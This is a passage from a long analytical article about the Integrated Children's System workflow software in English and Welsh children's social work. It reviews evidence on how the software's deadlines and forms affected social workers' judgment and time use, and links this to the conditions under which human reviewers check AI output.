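# How mandated workflow software changed social workers' judgment, and what that suggests for human review of AI

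## What was the Integrated Children's System?

The Integrated Children's System (ICS) was a government specification for children's social work in England and Wales. It set out what social workers should find out about a child, which standard forms they should record it on, and the order of the steps in a case. Software companies built products to the specification, councils bought them, and by 2008 every children's service in the two countries had to use one. These products were workflow software, which fixes the order, content and deadlines of the steps in a job and records whether people have done them.

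By March 2010 the government in England had stopped making the ICS compulsory, after social workers complained and researchers reported that it got in the way of the work. Researchers had closely observed how the software reorganised a skilled job. Their evidence still matters because many schemes for using AI safely depend on a skilled person checking the machine's output.

### From a referral to a decision

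Councils employ children's social workers to help children who may be suffering abuse or neglect, or whose families cannot cope without support. The work starts with a referral, when a teacher, health visitor, police officer, relative or neighbour contacts the council about a child. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2010), the first report of a review Eileen Munro led for the government, put the number of children referred in England at 547,000 in 2008/09 and 607,000 the year after. About 6 per cent of them were or became the subject of a formal child protection plan. So most of the job is picking out a small number of dangerous situations from a very large number of sad, muddled or harmless ones.

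A social worker checks whether the council already knows the family, rings the school and the health visitor, visits the home, talks to the parents and sees the child, alone if that seems right. Under the Children Act 1989, she must then decide whether the child is a "child in need", whom the council has a duty to help, and whether there is reasonable cause to suspect that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. If there is reasonable cause, the council must make formal enquiries, known as section 47 enquiries after the relevant part of the Act. Otherwise she may close the case, arrange some support, or recommend a longer assessment.

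Professional judgment in social work is the trained ability to decide what matters in a particular case and what to do about it when rules don't settle the matter, as they often don't. Munro points out that evidence of abuse can be ambiguous, since the cause of an injury can be hard to establish and a child's distress can have many sources. Similarly, a rule can oblige the council to respond to an anonymous phone call within a day, but somebody still has to work out whether the caller is malicious or frightened. Misjudging the caller can have terrible consequences. Victoria Climbié was eight when she died in London in 2000 after months of abuse. In *The Chiasmus of Design*, an observational study of five councils, Wastell, White and Broadhurst recall that a family friend had referred her twice and asked to remain anonymous. They also note that the public inquiry into her death found social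 services staff inclined to treat anonymous calls as malicious from the start.

### Where the system came from

The ICS predates the Climbié inquiry. *The Integrated Children's System* (Bell, Shaw and colleagues, 2007), the official evaluation of the pilot sites, traces the first mention of the ICS to a government paper, *Learning the Lessons*. Ministers published that paper on 29 June 2000 in reply to Sir Ronald Waterhouse's inquiry into the abuse of children in care in North Wales (Hansard, 2000).

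Most of the content was even older. In the 1990s, researchers designed a set of records, *Looking After Children*, to track how children in council care were doing. In 2000 the government added the Assessment Framework, which told social workers to consider a child's developmental needs, the parents' capacity to meet them, and the wider family and surroundings. The ICS combined the two. The policy argument behind it drew on research from 1995, which had suggested that social workers paid too much attention to risk and too little to what children needed.

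Lord Laming's 2003 report on the Climbié case made the project stricter. Laming criticised how social services had handled referrals and assessments, and inspectors had been finding similar weaknesses in how social workers recorded and passed on information. By then, British public services were normally run using targets. There was a decent reason to use them here. Munro, who is critical of the deadlines, accepts that they addressed a legitimate worry about "drift", cases in which a child might be at risk while little happened.

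Ministers presented the change as modest. In a written answer in November 2004, a minister explained that electronic records would replace paper ones for all children in need, and that this needed no new law because it was simply a better way to meet existing record-keeping duties (Hansard, 2004). The ICS was due to be in general use across England and Wales by January 2007. In their evaluation, published in May 2007, Bell and colleagues advised rolling the system out nationally in small steps because it had not yet been shown to be fit for purpose.

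### One specification, many systems

John Randall, a social worker who reviewed the designers' own book for the magazine *Community Care* in 2008, lists three parts of the ICS: a framework for assessing, planning, intervening and reviewing; a set of data that every children's service had to hold; and sample case records from which councils could build their own. The official definition called it "a conceptual framework, practice discipline and business process", and the designers insisted that it was "not an IT system in itself". By 2010 the official description had changed to include an electronic record for each child as one of the three parts.

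The sample records were the part of the system that social workers used every day. The government called them exemplars, and suppliers turned them into on-screen forms. The usual count is 26, but the *Guidance on ICS Recording Formats*, which the Department for Children, Schools and Families issued in March 2010, lists 27 "recording formats": seven for information, nine for assessment, six for planning and five for review. Many were meant to pass information to one another so that, in principle, nobody typed the same thing twice. Details from a first phone call would carry over into the referral record, and material from the assessments would carry over into the report for a child protection conference.

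Councils bought their software from competing suppliers, and the government tested the products against its list of requirements. Liquidlogic's Protocol ICS was the first to pass Phase 1b of the testing in full, according to Digital Health's *Liquidlogic system compliant with DCSF specification* (2007); councils had until 31 March 2008 to put a compliant system in place. The MJ's *It's the one for us* reported that Capita's One ICS also met the compulsory requirements. Despite the common test, ICS systems differed in every local authority, according to the department's *Strategic manager's guide* (March 2010).

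The evidence is harder to interpret because a social worker who told a researcher that she hated "ICS" might have meant the framework, the government's forms, or the product her council had bought. Each would need a different remedy.

### One referral, step by step

Suppose a teacher rings the council on Monday 4 June 2007 about a six-year-old who keeps coming to school hungry and today has a bruise on her arm. Someone opens a Contact Record and then a Referral and Information Record. The team has one working day, until the end of Tuesday, to decide on a response and log it. It can give advice, pass the matter to another agency, start an initial assessment (the first statutory look at a referred child's needs), or take no further action.

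In this case it starts one. The limit was seven working days from the referral, so the social worker has until Wednesday 13 June, and some of that time has already passed. She must see the girl, speak to the parents and the school, and fill in a form that Wastell and colleagues describe as typically ten pages long, with well over twenty free-text boxes on matters such as the child's "self-care skills" and the "family's social integration". The software keeps reminding her of the deadline. At one council in their study, it did this with traffic lights.

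A social worker could ask for more time to finish an initial assessment. Oxfordshire County Council, for instance, let a manager authorise an extension for recorded reasons, such as the need for an interpreter or a religious festival. But the Department for Communities and Local Government's *NI 059*, a national performance measure, tracked the proportion of initial assessments that a council finished within seven working days, and it appears to have counted an assessment as late even when there was a good reason for the delay.

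Under the rules in England by 2010, an initial assessment was complete only when the worker had discussed it with the family and the team manager had read and authorised it. In the councils that Wastell and colleagues studied, after 24 hours the system locked what workers had typed, and correcting it required special permission.

If the girl's needs look complicated, a core assessment follows, which is a much fuller study of her and her family. *NI 060*, the matching national measure from the Department for Communities and Local Government, gives the limit as 35 working days from the start of the assessment, in this case Wednesday 1 August. If the bruise looks as though somebody inflicted it, the social worker holds a strategy discussion with the police and others, records it, and carries out the section 47 enquiry through the core assessment. The outcome has its own record, and if the concern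 stands, there is also a report for a child protection conference and an accompanying plan.

The seven-day limit lasted until March 2010. The UK Government's *Working Together to Safeguard Children* (2010), its response to a consultation on the national guidance, reports that 74 per cent of the 132 people and bodies who answered the question favoured ten working days, and the government changed the guidance for England to match. Bell and colleagues and Wastell and colleagues were therefore both describing work under the seven-day limit. In 2013 the government abolished the separate initial assessment and its ten-day deadline but kept an overall maximum of 45 working days, the same as the old limits of ten and 35 days combined (UK Government, 2013).

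The 35-day deadline predated the software. It came from the Assessment Framework of 2000, and a council working on paper would have had to meet it too. The ICS added an on-screen countdown and a trail that managers and inspectors could audit. Because the deadlines and software reached social workers as one product, it is hard to say how much each contributed to what followed.

### What the designers hoped for

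According to Randall, the designers wanted better direct work with children, better outcomes for them, easier sharing of information between agencies, sounder planning and more use of performance management. These aims responded to specific failures. Schools, doctors, police and social services had each held only part of the information about a child, and the ICS was meant to give them a common language so that no child would be overlooked. Case files had been patchy, and a standard set of questions would show when nobody had asked about something. Councils had also been unable to combine the information in their files. If every social worker recorded the same items in the same way, managers could see how children in care were doing across a whole council, and central government could compare councils.

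The ideas behind the system were reasonable, and many of the people who had to use it agreed with them. Two thirds of those Bell and colleagues surveyed at the pilot sites thought the ICS was an advance on the earlier paper systems, though they also criticised the forms at length. The harshest criticism came from ethnographers, who observed the work in social work offices. In *When policy o'erleaps itself*, White, Wastell and colleagues (2010) concluded that rigid performance management and a centrally prescribed way of working had disrupted practice.

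### Three ways for skill to go missing

"Disrupted" could mean several things, and the differences matter a lot to anyone interested in competence. For example, a social worker with fifteen years' experience might be good at getting a frightened child to talk, but now spend most of the week on forms and make one hurried visit. She still has the skill, and could get the child to talk if she had the afternoon back, but in her current job she has no time, room or reason to use it.

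If instead she gets a free afternoon after some years of this and handles the conversation measurably worse than she used to, she has lost skill. Her colleague, who qualified last year, has only ever made hurried visits with the form in mind. His skill may be unformed, because the work no longer gives him the practice he would need to learn to hold such a conversation.

Social workers' complaints that they have no time to see families are good evidence that their skills are going unused, but almost no evidence that they have lost skills or never formed them. To show that someone has lost a skill, a researcher needs to know how well that person performed before and after. Researchers can test whether a skill failed to form by comparing people who trained under different conditions.

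### Why compare it with AI review?

Human oversight means that people can understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. A reviewer checks the system's output and can accept, correct or reject it. Oversight protects people only if the reviewer can still recognise a bad output.

Wastell and colleagues compare the ICS to automation, although it did not assess the girl with the bruise or recommend what to do about her, so the social worker had no judgment by the software to check. They use the psychologist James Reason's idea of a latent condition for error, a weakness designed into a system that makes later mistakes more likely. Their example is the aircraft cockpit, where designers automated parts of flying to make it safer. Pilots who were no longer steering had a weaker grasp of what the aircraft was doing, and they were more likely to make mistakes when they suddenly had to take over.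 Several serious accidents followed that pattern.

The parallel with autopilot is loose, because an autopilot flies the plane, whereas the ICS left the whole assessment to the social worker and governed only how she recorded it and by when. If her judgment suffered anyway, the cause has to be something milder than handing the task to a machine, such as the deadlines, the layout of the forms, or the time they took away from families. Someone who reviews AI outputs may well work under the same conditions, with a queue, a screen and a target, and also has the machine's answer in front of them.

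## How did the software change the way social workers reasoned about a case?

The detailed evidence comes largely from one research project, funded by the Economic and Social Research Council. White, Pithouse and Wastell (2009) reported on it to the Council in *Error, blame and responsibility in child welfare*, and the researchers drew at least six papers from the same fieldwork. The papers agree with one another, but because they share that fieldwork, their number shouldn't count for much.

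The researchers worked in five local authorities: a London borough, a county council, a metropolitan borough in the north of England, a unitary authority, and a rural authority in Wales. They concentrated on 15 initial assessment teams, which handle new referrals at what social workers call the "front door". *Risk, Instrumentalism and the Humane Project in Social Work* (Broadhurst, Hall and colleagues, 2010) reports final totals, over twenty months, of 280 days observing and analysing everyday practice, 60 formal interviews and 12 focus groups. By the time of the first papers, in 2009, the researchers had completed about 240 of those days, all the interviews and 10 of the focus groups. They also sat in on meetings and read case files.

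Ethnography of this kind, in which researchers watch people at work for long periods and ask them about it, suits the question well. Few social workers would admit in a survey that they close cases about teenagers without looking into them, but they may tell a researcher who has been around the office for weeks. Ethnographers rarely count things, however, so they can establish that a practice existed and how it worked, but usually not how often it happened.

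### Deciding before the facts were in

Teams reported between 80 and well over 300 referrals a month, and four of the five sites received far more contacts than staff could deal with. Staff had to make a decision on each contact within a working day. Wastell and colleagues quote an administrative worker who took five or six pages of notes while the phone kept ringing and couldn't make them out afterwards. A team leader in one of the busiest offices described having 50 contacts in the inbox to clear by the end of the day, and said the effect was that "we are looking to close cases not open them".

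In stretched teams, the threshold for helping a child depended partly on how many other children were already in the system. In an article for practitioners in *Community Care*, White reports that a senior practitioner described managers emailing staff to stop allocating cases, and a team leader often recording "no further action" to bring the numbers down. A referral that would have led to a visit in a quiet week might therefore lead to no action in a busy one, even though nothing about the child had changed. Some reorganisations made this worse. Where a council had replaced the local office's customer care officer with a central call centre, staff consistently said that more contacts reached them as referrals. The officer used to settle the less relevant ones over the phone with the duty social worker.

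Teams coped by deflecting work. They got cases out of the inbox by sending referrals back to the referrer with a request for more information, or by pointing families towards another agency. Wastell and colleagues accept that both are sensible in moderation, since a teacher may well know more than she put in her first message and another agency may be the right one.

When there was no time to find out more, staff judged referrals by surface details, mainly who had called and the child's age. They routinely classed anonymous referrals as malicious, and often treated those from neighbours and relatives as suspect too. For children aged 13 to 15, they routinely recorded "no further action", reasoning that these children must have lived with the problem for a long time and be quite resilient. At one site, the team sent the parents an automatic letter after the first and second notifications of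 domestic violence and visited only after the third.

Some of these rules contain a reasonable guess. Some anonymous callers are malicious, and a team that ignored them all might be right more often than wrong. But nobody had time to collect the facts that would identify the exceptions. The rule about teenagers looks weak even as a guess, because years of living with a problem might equally show that nobody had helped. The teams would also have found it hard to discover their mistakes. In the busiest ones, staff had no time to tell the referrer what they had decided, and the referrer was often the person most likely to object.

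One social worker had a section 47 enquiry under way with a family she thought was about to fall apart, and an anonymous referral from a neighbour about a different family. She put the first family ahead, saying she didn't know whether there was a real risk in the second case but that it sounded "a bit malicious". Her decision was defensible, but having two families and not enough time was reason enough for it. Calling the referral malicious turned a shortage of time into a judgment about the caller, which anyone who opened the file later might take for a finding.

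Experienced workers told Wastell and colleagues that the pace worried them. The researchers also saw signs that staff, especially newer staff, were coming to regard it as normal, which bears on whether newcomers ever learned another way to work.

### What counted as seeing the child

If a referral was accepted, a social worker had what was left of seven working days to make enquiries, visit the family and write up the assessment. A team manager told the researchers that staff completed most initial assessments after one contact with the family, and saw real risk in judging from such a "snapshot".

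The researchers found that social workers tended to stop an assessment as soon as they could. In one case, a grandmother had raised concerns about a baby. The team rang the health visitor, who had seen the baby recently and thought things were less serious than the grandmother had alleged, and the team closed the case. The team leader called this "a bit cheeky". Closing the case may have been right, since a health visitor is a trained observer and this one had seen the child. A social worker elsewhere described being tempted to skip the call to the school when a case didn't look serious, or to decide that there was enough information because the school was on holiday. The seven-day limit made no allowance for school holidays, sick health visitors or families who were out.

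In one disagreement, a manager asked why an assessment wasn't finished, and the social worker was waiting for the health visitor to call back. The manager replied that if the social worker had already decided the case was one for family support, nothing the health visitor said would change the outcome. The social worker refused to sign an assessment without the information. The manager's argument has some basis in decision theory, where a fact is worth waiting for only if it could change what you do. But it fails when the provisional decision is based on very little information, because then almost any fact could change it.

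Managers also had little discretion. A team manager complained that the system had no free-text box where staff could explain that they had missed the deadline because they had made several home visits and nobody had let them in. The statistics would show only that the authority had not completed the assessment in time. A worker could get extra days by invoking "safeguarding", the official word for protecting children from harm, but only if the case was so clearly serious that nobody would object, so the uncertain cases, where more time might have helped most, had the weakest claim to it.

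One social worker recounted how a new manager had pointed out that the form asked "has the child been seen?" rather than "have you seen the child?", so the answer could be yes, with a note that a teacher had seen the child. The social worker remarked that a teacher had probably seen Victoria Climbié too, and asked what the point of an assessment was without seeing the children.

The story is one worker's account of one suggestion, so it doesn't show how many yeses on the forms meant that a teacher had seen the child, but it does show how a yes could mislead. The purpose of the visit was for a trained person to talk to the child alone and form a view of how she was developing and what she needed, which is hard to do properly in a single visit. A yes recorded only that somebody had seen her, so anyone counting yeses in head office could not have known whether that conversation and assessment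 had taken place.

Wastell and colleagues think that many workers lacked knowledge they could only have got face to face, so they relied on reasons that would stand up in an audit, such as missed health appointments or poor school attendance. Other professionals often supplied these facts, which are relevant but also the easiest to collect without meeting the family.

The case files are the closest the study comes to evidence of consequences. Among open cases, the researchers often found repeated initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before the team took the case on. Closing cases too early would produce this pattern, but so would family problems that simply grew. A search of open files also misses the families whose cases a team closed quickly and correctly.

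### The family's story in pieces

The boxes on the initial assessment form followed the government's list of topics. A social worker usually came back from a home visit with a story: the mother had lost her job in March, the boyfriend had moved in soon after, and the older boy had stopped going to school. To enter this on the form, she had to split it between the child's development, the parents, and the family's wider circumstances. The form had no natural place for the order of events or for her suspicion that one had led to another.

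Wastell and colleagues read 65 children's records at one site. They found very little information, scattered across so many boxes that they struggled to form a picture of the child or the family. On screen, they had trouble telling what a social worker had typed from the form's own headings and explanatory notes.

Workers at all five sites had come up with the same workaround, "front and backing". They filled in the referral at the front and the outcome at the back and left out the middle sections. When a researcher asked one social worker about the middle of the document, the worker replied, "What middle document?" The worker then laughed and conceded that there was a page about the child, where they would always put something, but explained that "this is initial assessment". Evidently this worker had a settled idea of what a first look at a family was for, and didn't think it required most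 of the form.

Workers also had to create a separate record for each sibling, so they copied and pasted, and wrote accounts vague enough to fit every child. One worker said the way to handle a case likely to end in no further action was to "massage the information" and write in the plural, as in "the children presented". But children in one household can be in very different positions, so an account that fits all of them will tend to leave out whatever was true of only one.

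Mistakes were common because people typed fast, and the busiest teams sometimes had students fill in overdue records for cases they knew nothing about. Once the system locked an entry, workers might ask for permission to correct a glaring error, such as a note in the wrong file, but improving an unclear sentence was too much trouble, so the next reader had to work with it as it was. In one of two conference versions of their paper, Wastell and colleagues call the lock entirely rational from an auditor's point of view, since a record that anyone can rewrite later is poor evidence.

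The core assessment had the opposite fault, because the printed version could contain statements the worker had never meant to make. A student social worker in a team for disabled children told Broadhurst and colleagues that items on the form came out in the family's copy as statements in bold. One of these, that the child regularly wet and soiled the bed, could appear even though the worker had not said so, and parents understandably protested that it wasn't true.

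All this evidence is about records, and a worker who skipped the middle pages may still have thought hard about the family. But writing an assessment is one of the points at which a social worker has to work out whether her impressions are consistent, and front and backing removed most of that exercise. Other people also depended on the record to follow her reasoning. A colleague who picked up the case after a second referral would have the first caller's complaint and the first worker's conclusion, with little to connect them.

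### Reasoning outside the form

Front and backing is a workaround, an unofficial way to meet the software's requirements without doing the job as it prescribes. Some other workarounds protected children better. When seven days had not been enough to be confident about a child, some teams logged the initial assessment as complete, which met the target, and kept the case open for "review" while they continued their enquiries. This gave social workers the time they needed, but the official figures showed an assessment finished on schedule and not how long a careful assessment takes. Wastell and colleagues point out that even constructive workarounds survive only while inspectors and senior managers fail to notice them.

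The researchers think the electronic system left less room to improvise than paper would have. White gives the example of a team manager who used to divide incoming work with her fellow managers in a way that suited them. Under the new system, all of it went into a single electronic box, and they lost track of who was doing what. *Children's services in the iron cage of performance management* (Wastell, White and colleagues, 2010) reports clear signs that social workers' discretion had shrunk.

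Broadhurst and colleagues still found it, however, in longer-term work after the initial assessment, where social workers moved back and forth between the procedure and the particular family. The student in the disabled children's team was assessing a girl whose school had mentioned that she sometimes smelled and was prone to head lice. Under the form's heading of "parenting capacity", that could easily read as neglect. He put it down to how hard it was to get her to sit still in a bath, and wrote that in the assessment. When the parents objected to parts of his draft, he went through it with them and changed the wording, because he wanted them to accept a service he thought would help.

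In another case, a team of health, education and social work staff had to assess a couple before their baby was born. The father had served twelve years for murdering the mother of his older children in front of them. The probation service, which supervises offenders in the community, rated him a low risk to the public. The team was uneasy with that rating, which didn't measure what they had to assess. They worked with the couple and watched how they responded, and the father went from subtle aggression to thanking them. Several months later the baby was with the mother and doing well.

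Broadhurst and colleagues chose these cases as typical and rich in detail, and they describe their account as "descriptive rather than evaluative". That caution is necessary because a sceptical reader could see the student's redrafting either as good judgment or as a trainee letting parents talk him out of recording signs of neglect, and we can't tell from the paper which it was. Broadhurst and colleagues acknowledge that informal reasoning can go wrong, but they do establish that social workers went on reasoning about families in ways that the forms didn't capture, at least where their teams gave them room. The student's team disliked the template and let him depart from it.

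### Latent conditions and requisite variety

The researchers used theories of safety and control from outside social work to explain what they saw. They did not want to blame individuals. Social workers at all five sites skipped most of a form, which suggests that the form was the cause rather than individual carelessness.

James Reason calls such design faults latent conditions for error, which he traces to decisions by designers, managers and people who write procedures. Some create workplace conditions that provoke mistakes, such as time pressure or inexperience. Others leave lasting weaknesses in the defences meant to catch mistakes, such as unworkable procedures or unreliable indicators. Either kind can remain for years before it combines with someone's slip and an unlucky case to cause harm.

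The ICS findings fit both descriptions. Having only seven days and a single visit led social workers to make hasty judgments. Managers and inspectors could not trust indicators such as a "yes" that meant a teacher had seen the child, or an assessment marked complete while enquiries went on, and locked errors were lasting weaknesses. Wastell and colleagues say that a small group of senior civil servants and expert advisers led the design, with very little input from practising social workers, and that requests to simplify the forms routinely failed. White and colleagues attribute the flaws to that history and to an "audit-driven, inspectorial ideology".

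Latent conditions are easy to find but hard to rule out. If a weakness can lie dormant for years, a year without an accident is no evidence that it isn't there. An investigator can use the idea to decide where to look, but finding out whether a particular weakness matters requires counting errors with and without it.

The researchers also borrowed the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A system's "variety" is the number of different states it can be in. According to the law, anyone trying to keep a system within acceptable bounds needs a range of responses that matches the range of things the system can do.

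Ashby's simplest case shows the reasoning behind the slogan "only variety absorbs variety". Suppose families turn up in 12 relevantly different situations, a team has 3 possible responses, and any given response leads to a different result in each situation. However the team chooses, there will be at least 4 different results (12 divided by 3). If only one of those results is acceptable, the team will sometimes miss it. The team would need at least 12 responses to get the acceptable result every time.

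Wastell and colleagues apply this to standardisation, which at its extreme means giving every case the same response. They argue that rules and procedures are abstractions and lack variety, so the variety has to come from people who can adapt to each family. On this view, a bureaucracy cannot work without discretion. They also cite the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that failures occur when a system has more variety than the people who must regulate it.

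This is a persuasive argument against complete standardisation, but it is less help in deciding how much standardisation is too much. The researchers did not count the relevant situations of families or the responses open to social workers, and the ICS was far from complete standardisation. The government prescribed the questions and the deadlines, but social workers still decided what to make of the answers. The law also applies awkwardly to the worst practices in the study. "Close it if the child is over 13" is a very crude standard response, but busy teams devised it themselves rather than getting it from the government. If the theory is right, they used their remaining discretion to ignore differences between cases because they didn't have time to respond to them.

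### How much of this was the software?

Wastell and colleagues say that they present their findings in a "designedly polemical tone", which is a reason to read them with caution. They had no comparison group, such as similar teams working on paper under the same deadlines or the same teams before the ICS arrived, so they can't separate the effect of the software from that of the deadlines, the forms or the shortage of staff. They trace the failings to the rigid workflow and the overcomplicated forms rather than to the IT itself, though the software enforced both more thoroughly than paper would have done.

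They didn't measure harm to children either, and their wording varies. The abstract of one conference version of the design paper says the unsafe practices "increase the risk of errors". The other version, which appeared the same year from the same fieldwork, says they "put children at greater risk". Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues (2010), in *Performing 'Initial Assessment'*, say more carefully that attempts to increase safety "may have had the contrary effect". The evidence supports this more careful claim. To support a stronger one, someone would have had to properly investigate a sample of the cases that teams closed quickly and see how many the teams had got wrong, ideally alongside a similar sample from teams working differently.

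Some of the habits also predated the system. Staff were already treating anonymous calls as malicious at the time of the Climbié case, years before councils had to use the ICS. The software can't have created that prejudice, though the pressure to close cases quickly may have kept it going. Fear of blame also played a part. White, Broadhurst and colleagues (2009), in *Whither practice-near research in the modernization programme*, describe children's services as a high-blame environment and included the expectation of blame in their study. A social worker who expects blame has reason to prefer a defensible entry to an informative one, whatever software she uses.

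Workload is the biggest rival explanation, and the researchers' own evidence supports it. They say they highlighted teams under pressure to bring out the risks, and that teams with fewer referrals and better resources managed the tensions better, without the same ingrained reliance on short-cuts. Those quieter teams used the same kind of system and faced the same seven-day limit, so if the software alone had caused the hasty closures, they should have appeared there to the same extent. A later study of front-door decisions, done for the Department for Education after the ICS stopped being compulsory in England, also puts time and workload pressure first in its analysis, as a cause of greater reliance on intuition.

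But workload doesn't explain everything. Timescales and targets seemed to dominate even in the quieter teams, and a social worker described moving cases on to meet them when this was probably not in the family's best interests. Front and backing appeared at all five sites, including the one where staff could keep up with the referrals. With fewer cases, a social worker could have waited for the health visitor to ring back, but she would still have had a ten-page form with no obvious place for the family's story, and 24 hours to correct it.

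## How much time did recording take, and what did it displace?

Social workers complained that the ICS kept them at their desks when they should have been with families. Two research teams, at York and Loughborough, estimated how much time it took. Both had to rely on social workers' memories, and neither studied the same social work teams before and after the software was introduced. Their figures are therefore rough, but they give little support to the claim, circulating by 2009, that the computer took up 80 per cent of the day.

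The York team's official evaluation, which advised ministers to roll the system out in small steps, studied two English and two Welsh authorities that piloted the ICS between 2004 and 2006. According to the team's summary in Community Care, only one of the four had the full system running across the whole authority after two and a half years, and that one had changed it a good deal. The government had the report in May 2007. Community Care's *Warnings of database flaws buried* reported that a year later the government had published only its own seven-page summary of the report, which ran to more than 200 pages, and that the summary omitted the recommendations. The blog Jump Page GO carries the report's text in parts, with the survey in *York Report Part 2* and the time study in *York Report Part 3*.

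### Hours per assessment

For the time study, the York researchers asked team leaders to give a questionnaire to whichever workers had most recently finished a particular form, such as an initial assessment. Each worker estimated how long the whole piece of work had taken and divided the time among six activities: dealing with other agencies, supervision, contact with the child or family, contact with people such as neighbours, entering data, and everything else, including travel and analysis. The researchers got 72 questionnaires back, two thirds of their target. They didn't use timesheets, which would have been more accurate, because they didn't want to add to the workload they were studying.

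As a check, Bell and colleagues compared the sum of each worker's six estimates with the same worker's overall estimate. The two matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. This suggests that the workers' arithmetic was sound, but it is little evidence that they remembered their time accurately.

Most initial assessments took around ten hours. On average, workers spent 2.56 of those hours entering data and 2.5 in direct contact with the child or family. Nobody could detect a gap of less than four minutes from memory, so the two times are best treated as about equal. A core assessment took 8.47 hours of data entry, but on average workers spent longer than that with the family, and even longer with other agencies.

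Data entry took 15.5 per cent of the time across all 72 pieces of work. Six cases lowered that figure by taking between 133 and 196 hours each, whereas most core assessments, plans and reviews took about 20. Using the report's averages, those six account for at least 800 of the sample's roughly 2,100 hours. Four of them concerned children whom workers had assessed as at risk of harm, and the children were mostly very young. Without the largest cases, data entry rises to 27.1 per cent of the time, and it exceeds contact with the family in core assessments, too.

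Both percentages are correct. A manager who wants to know where all the hours went needs the first. The second is closer to what a social worker with ordinary cases would have experienced, and it makes the complaints easier to understand. In the *Community Care* summary, the York team wrote that social workers doing assessments spent more time inputting data than talking to the child or family, but did not mention that for core assessments this was true only when the largest cases were excluded. The team had been more cautious in the full report, which described the demands of data entry as considerable, but not so extreme that social workers could be regarded as "nothing but clerks".

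The study covered only finished assessments, plans and reviews, so neither percentage is a share of the working week. Both leave out time spent on assessments that were started but never formally ended, and the researchers had evidence that there were many of these.

### What gave way

The time study had no baseline from before the ICS, so it can't show that data entry reduced the time spent with families. For that, the York team relied on staff opinion. In April 2006 it surveyed staff in three of the authorities and received 52 replies, a response rate of 56 per cent. Seven out of eight respondents thought the ICS required more time on recording, and 83 per cent agreed that it cut the time available for seeing clients. Just over half said it also took longer to find information.

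Most of the same people seem to have liked the idea of an electronic record but disliked the ICS itself. Bell and colleagues found that 71 per cent still expected it to lead to major improvements in time, and 89 per cent thought it was good that social workers were using computers. Half thought the ICS helped with analysis and assessment. But 73 per cent said it separated pieces of information that belonged together, and 85 per cent wanted it "drastically simplified". The researchers admit that the last figure would probably have been different without the word "drastically".

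Everyone in three teams answered the survey, but in another team only one of a possible 12 people did. Asked to score the ICS out of 100, with 50 as average, social workers gave it 36. Respondents as a whole, who included unqualified assistants, gave it 46. People who had used the system for longer were, if anything, less satisfied, and social workers who had used computers at work before the ICS liked it less than those who hadn't. These results count against the explanation that staff disliked the system because they were new to it or afraid of computers.

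In the time study, workers in one authority spent longer on core assessments than those in another, both entering data and seeing families. If data entry simply used up visiting time, the authority that spent longer on data entry should have spent less time with families. The researchers suspected that team leaders' expectations or available resources explained the difference better than the forms did. A comparison of only two authorities is weak evidence, but it suggests that a team that takes more trouble over a case both visits more and writes more.

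The seven-day deadline may also have reduced social workers' contact with other agencies. The York team examined 350 initial assessments from one authority, whose form had spaces for ten contributing agencies and ten other workers. All of those spaces were blank in all 350 assessments. Staff explained that they were reluctant to involve another agency because they then lost control of how long the assessment took. Some may have phoned a school without recording it, since workers in that authority left most of the form empty. Still, the explanation fits the short-cuts that White's team observed, and it means that a deadline could discourage a phone call even when there was time to make it.

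### Before and after

*How Social Workers Spend Their Time* (Holmes, McDermid and colleagues, 2009) reports figures from before and after the change. In 2001–02, a Loughborough University team ran 17 focus groups in six authorities that still kept most of their records on paper. In 2007–08, after the ICS had arrived, it ran 47 more in six other authorities. Each time, the team asked staff how long they spent on the standard tasks for a "standard case", meaning a child in council care who lived with a foster family inside the authority's area and had no identified extra needs. Direct work meant contact with the child or family. Indirect work covered everything else, including travel, meetings with other professionals and paperwork.

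| Task | 2001–02: total hours | 2001–02: direct share | 2007–08: total hours | 2007–08: direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on care and finding a first placement | 10.25 | 20% | 19.6 | 39% |
| First care plan | 4.5 | 0% | 16.6 | 17% |
| Maintaining the placement, per month | 8.5 | 47% | 22.6 | 42% |
| Review | 5.25 | 0% | 17.9 | 16% |
| Court proceedings for a care order | 78 | 18% | 38.6 | 27% |

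The monthly time spent maintaining the placement, which is the continuing work of visiting the child and keeping things going, rose from 8.5 hours to about 22.6. Direct contact more than doubled, from 4 hours to nearly 9.5, but indirect work grew faster, so the direct share fell from 47 to 42 per cent. The figures could be quoted accurately either to criticise the ICS, by citing the falling share, or to defend it, by citing the rising hours.

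It is hard to say how much of the change was real. No authority took part in both rounds, so some of the difference may be between places rather than years. Holmes and colleagues also point out that they collected the data to cost services, not to test the ICS. The average caseload had also fallen from 21 children to 14, while the average working week had barely changed, from 45 hours to 46, so social workers could have given each child more time whatever software they used.

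Staff also changed how they divided their work into tasks. In 2001–02 they discussed the care plan with a child during an ordinary visit and counted the time under maintaining the placement, which is why the table shows zeros even though staff did speak to the children. By 2007–08 they thought of planning and reviews as separate tasks and often made extra visits for them. The same shift probably explains why the time for moving a young person on to leaving care services fell from 48 hours to 8.5, which the software is unlikely to have caused.

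The later estimates also can't be literally true. Fourteen children at 22.6 hours each would take about 317 hours a month, and a 46-hour week provides about 200. The earlier figures just fit, since 21 children at 8.5 hours each would take about 179 of the 195 hours available. Perhaps the later groups described a month in which every possible task came up. The Loughborough team had seen something similar in a study of a specialist fostering programme, where focus groups gave higher figures than records of the work, apparently because people remembered the crises. If staff overstated every activity by the same proportion, each activity's share of the total would still be correct, but there is no way to check whether they did.

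The focus groups are more useful on how recording competed with other work. Staff said they could take some steps, such as finding a suitable placement or transferring a case to another team, only through the system, so a child whose record was incomplete might not get a service. One team said that its priority had once been visiting families, but that this requirement had made its priorities less clear. Finishing the paperwork for one review triggered the reminder for the next, so late paperwork could delay the next review. Completing the form before visiting the family could therefore be rational, and even kind to the child.

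Some of the lost time came from poor equipment. Staff in 20 of the 47 groups had often lost work when the system crashed. In five of the six authorities, staff felt they had too little remote access to write reports quietly at home, and in nine groups people went into the office at weekends to get some peace. But an intake team said that once someone had entered a family's details properly, the next worker saved a great deal of time by not having to ring round other teams for the information.

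Holmes and colleagues conclude that the ICS was one of several changes that contributed to the growth in indirect work. Another was that by 2007–08 all six authorities required social workers to put a written case to a panel of managers before placing a child, which only one of the first six had done. Meetings with other professionals had also increased.

### What the recording produced

Time spent on records can be worthwhile if the records are good. The York team found that 1,852 of the 10,443 records of contacts and initial assessments it obtained were duplicates. Only two of the four authorities could supply any data for the exercise.

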